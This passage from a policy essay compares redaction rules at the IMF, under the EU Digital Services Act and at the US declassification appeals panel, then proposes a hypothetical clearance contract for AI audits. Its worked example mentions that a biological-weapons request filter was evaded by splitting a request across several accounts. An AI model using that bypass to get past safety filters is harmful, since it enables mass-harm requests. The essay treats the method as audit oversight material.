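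Governments may also ask for corrections, but these must not change the staff's assessment, extend an argument, add information or improve the presentation. A separate IMF department reviews the requests. *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for three years. The deletion figures below exclude cuts that the IMF's own rules on debt forecasts have required since 2022.

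| Year | Deletion requests | Approved | Correction requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32 | 38% | 1,349 | 82% |
| 2022 | 80 | 39% | 1,564 | 78% |
| 2023 | 137 | 75% | 2,012 | 83% |

In 2021 and 2022 the reviewers turned down about three deletion requests in five, even though refusing a member government is usually awkward. In 2023 they turned down only one in four, and approved deletions rose from about 31 to about 103. Mandel and colleagues attribute the higher approval rate to the required deletions on debt, but the rate nearly doubled even excluding those. Governments may have learned to ask only for what the rules allow, or the reviewers may have become more lenient, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

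Corrections are the more likely way to soften a report's wording, because they are so common. In 2023, 97 per cent of the published reports on advanced economies had corrections, not counting typing errors and trivial factual mistakes. Of the requests that reviewers rejected, about half were attempts to improve the presentation, and a third would have extended an argument or added information. Only 2 per cent, or about seven requests, would have openly altered the staff's assessment.

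The IMF has sometimes checked whether its reviewers follow the rules. In 2009 it found that most changes complied, but that a minority did not and toned down the reports' message. It still concluded that the rules had helped to keep reports candid. In 2013 it examined samples again and judged that about 5 per cent of deletions, and 10 per cent of corrections meant to clear up ambiguity, fell in a "gray zone" of changes that did not fully comply. Few overseers have published anything comparable about their own drafts. The IMF could do so because it records each request and the reason for it.

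Even with the list, a member government can block a whole report, because publication needs its consent. The IMF normally treats a lack of objection as consent, but 27 members have insisted on giving it explicitly. Members rarely block reports. They published 98 per cent of the main country reports from 2023, on average 14 days after the IMF's board considered them. Türkiye took 212 days to publish its report, and five members had left at least one report unpublished by mid-2024.

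The EU's Digital Services Act takes that veto away from the largest online platforms and search engines, which must hire an outside auditor every year. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The European Commission tells companies that the published version must be as complete as possible. They may remove information only if publishing it might reveal confidential information, seriously weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users.

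The company applies this list to its own audit, and "confidential information" could cover much more than the trade secrets that the Illinois law protects. But according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a company that removes anything must send the complete report and its reasons to the Commission and a national regulator. Officials can therefore compare the two versions, which Illinois officials may be unable to do. The public does not automatically see the reasons, and there appears to be no public count of the cuts like the IMF's.

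Nineteen companies published the first round of audits at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Google (2025) labelled the next report on its app store a "Non-Confidential Version", so readers know that a fuller one may exist. KPMG found no published audit from the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX by December 2025. Neither was necessarily late, because the three months allowed for publication start only when a company receives its report.

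The companies had more influence over the audits themselves. The DSA Observatory found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks used to judge their own compliance. If a benchmark is lenient, the report can be favourable without any cuts.

### Who has the last word

A deadline and a closed list still leave room for disputes over particular passages. In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel settles such disputes over classified documents. Anyone may ask an agency to review a document for release, and if the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can eventually appeal to the panel. Its rulings bind the whole government, and only the President can reverse them, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which provides the panel's staff.

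The panel often rules against agencies. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on 7, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) reports that the panel upheld agencies in full 7 per cent of the time in 2017.

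These rates show that an agency's first answer can be much more restrictive than security requires, as the negotiations over the CIA detention study also suggested. They do not show that agencies are wrong about most of what they classify, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents are old. The 2024 cases, for example, included papers on Laos in 1961.

The panel's main weakness is its backlog. About 1,200 appeals were waiting in 2018, and more than 1,200 were waiting in August 2026. In fiscal year 2024 the panel received 34 new appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 without a ruling, mostly or entirely because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn. At that pace it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. It decided only two appeals in 2020 and six in 2021, according to the National Archives (2023). LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that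 the panel also takes cases out of order, so requesters have little idea when theirs will come up. One appeal it decided in August 2026 has a 2008 case number, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

More than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed deadlines, usually a year for a first decision or 180 days for an internal appeal. Under procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August, the panel may send such a case back, and the agency then gets the same period again. An agency that does nothing can therefore keep a document secret for another year. More promisingly, the procedures also require agencies to rewrite their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, so one decision could settle many later disputes.

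Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war also had a protocol for disputes over publishing government documents, under which the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, made the final decision. The Cabinet Secretary could read every document and understood the security issues, but also served the government whose papers were in dispute. The American panel draws its members from interested departments too, including Defense, State and Justice. Its advantage is that several of them vote, so the agency that wants to keep a document secret does not decide alone.

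### A clearance agreement for an AI audit

An auditor and an AI developer could combine these rules in a contract. In a hypothetical version, they choose an arbiter before the audit begins, when neither knows what the findings will be. The arbiter may see the developer's secrets, has no financial interest in either side, and is paid from a fund both sides have already contributed to.

The contract allows cuts on four grounds:

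- **Unrepaired weakness:** details that would help someone attack the system. They come out 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after the report if there is no fix, unless the arbiter renews the cut.
- **Dangerous instructions:** information that could help someone cause mass harm. These cuts do not expire.
- **Trade secrets:** technical information that gives competitors an advantage. These cuts last one year.
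- **Personal data:** details that identify private individuals. These cuts do not expire.

Embarrassment is not a ground, and neither is confidentiality by itself. The arbiter must choose the smallest cut that prevents the harm.

| Day | Step | If somebody misses the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both sides announce the audit, its scope and the publication date | The auditor announces it alone |
| 60 | The auditor sends the draft to the developer | The auditor explains the delay publicly, and later dates move back equally |
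| 74 | The developer sends factual comments with evidence, and redaction requests under one of the four grounds | The draft stands |
| 81 | The auditor answers each comment and request | Unanswered requests go to the arbiter |
| 84 | The developer refers refused requests to the arbiter | The passages stay in |
| 94 | The arbiter rules | A deputy has until day 124, and the disputed passages stay out until then |
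| 100 | The auditor publishes the report and a log of removals | Not applicable: nobody else's permission is needed |

On day 100 the auditor also sends the full text to a regulator, as platforms in the EU must do when they remove something from a published audit report. The explanation required on day 60 matters because an audit can stall long before clearance. If the developer has not handed over its records, the auditor can say so publicly instead of waiting up to 23 months, as GAO did for some Pentagon records.

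A missed deadline never stops the report, but it can affect whether a disputed passage is published. If both the arbiter and the deputy fail to rule, a trade-secret claim lapses on day 124 and the passage is published. Passages that the developer has called dangerous, or that contain personal data, are withheld until somebody rules, because publishing them by accident could do irreversible harm.

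Suppose that the draft contains this passage:

> The filter for requests about biological weapons failed in 31 of 100 tests when testers split one request across several accounts. Staff reported the weakness in March. The company released the model in May without fixing it.

By day 74 the developer has sent an internal record showing that staff reported the weakness on 2 April, so the auditor changes "March" to "April". The developer also calls the last sentence unbalanced because engineers are now working on a fix, and it supplies their plan from June. The auditor adds a sentence about the plan but keeps the criticism because the company did release the model with the weakness.

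The developer then asks to remove the entire passage on the grounds that it describes an unrepaired weakness. The auditor agrees to cut the words "split one request across several accounts", because they tell an attacker what to do, but refuses to cut the rest. On day 84, the developer takes the dispute to the arbiter.

The developer's best argument is that publishing the number, 31 filter failures in 100 tests, tells readers that a way past it exists and often works, which may encourage them to look for it. The developer has no similar argument about the dates, which show only what the company knew when it released the model. On day 94 the arbiter keeps both in the report. Another arbiter might reasonably have withheld the number for a few weeks, but customers need to know how often the filter fails when deciding whether to rely on it.

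On day 100 the public reads:

> The filter for requests about biological weapons failed in 31 of 100 tests when testers [six words removed: unrepaired weakness]. Staff reported the weakness in April. The company released the model in May without fixing it. In June its engineers drew up a plan for a fix.

The log records that the developer asked to remove the whole passage, the auditor agreed to cut six words, and the arbiter refused to cut the rest. It also records when the auditor will publish the six words. The auditor adds whether the cut affects any conclusion, a question METR answered about Anthropic's redactions. If the fix reaches users on day 120, the auditor restores the words on day 150. The public can see if a developer routinely asks for far more than it gets, which gives developers a reason to request less.

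### Objections to fixed clearance rules

A fixed publication date could force the release of dangerous details. Project Zero's practice partly supports this worry, because the team does publish flaws that nobody has repaired, and it added the 30-day wait after a fix to reduce the risk of attacks. The problem could be harder for AI audits, which might reveal a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody can fix that after publication the way a software maker can fix a flaw. The invented contract therefore sets no expiry date on cuts to dangerous instructions.

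But a report can usually keep its findings without such details. ISOO's *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP* describes military presentations from the commission's files that the appeals panel released with comparatively few redactions. Those redactions protect details of how the US government would continue to function in a catastrophe. The papers were about 25 years old, which made it easier to decide what to redact. An arbiter with ten days to review a report on a current AI system would make more mistakes, both by releasing details that should be withheld and by withholding details that could be released.

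Companies might also refuse to admit an auditor on these terms, and no existing example shows that they would accept. EU law requires platforms and search engines to undergo audits, accident investigators act for governments, and Project Zero needs no permission. The IMF is the closest example, because its members may block publication but hardly ever do. But governments have strong reasons to cooperate with the IMF. In 2023 they published every report on a loan programme, and a country that wants a loan needs the IMF more than a developer needs an auditor.

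This is the most serious objection for voluntary audits. METR accepted a veto in its early reviews of Anthropic's reports and later got broader access in exchange for redactions. If it had insisted on an outside arbiter, it might not have got the early reviews or the broader access. Developers would have more reason to sign if large customers or insurers asked all of them for the same terms. In Illinois, lawmakers could add an arbiter and a deadline for drafts without risking access, which the law already guarantees.

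Arbiters may lack expertise or independence. The American panel's record is fairly reassuring on expertise, since its members come from departments that classify information. Its record on independence is mixed. The members have still released most of the documents that reach them, but they may be less willing to overrule a colleague on a recent scandal than on a telegram from 1963, and the available figures do not separate recent cases from old ones.

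Few people both know enough about advanced AI to judge a redaction and have never worked for a developer, invested in one or hoped to do either. Europe's platform audits had a similar shortage of independent experts. KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all of the first round, and Tech Policy Press reported that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. A panel of three arbiters, including a security specialist from outside the industry, would reduce the influence of any one arbiter's ties to a developer. Publishing each ruling would let others notice if an arbiter always sides with developers.

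The existing examples give more reason to worry about capacity. The appeals panel has expertise and binding authority, but someone who appealed in 2008 waited until 2026 for an answer. An underfunded AI arbiter would develop the same backlog, and the developer could then keep a passage out of the report merely by calling it dangerous. The fund therefore has to pay for a deputy and enough staff before the first dispute arrives.
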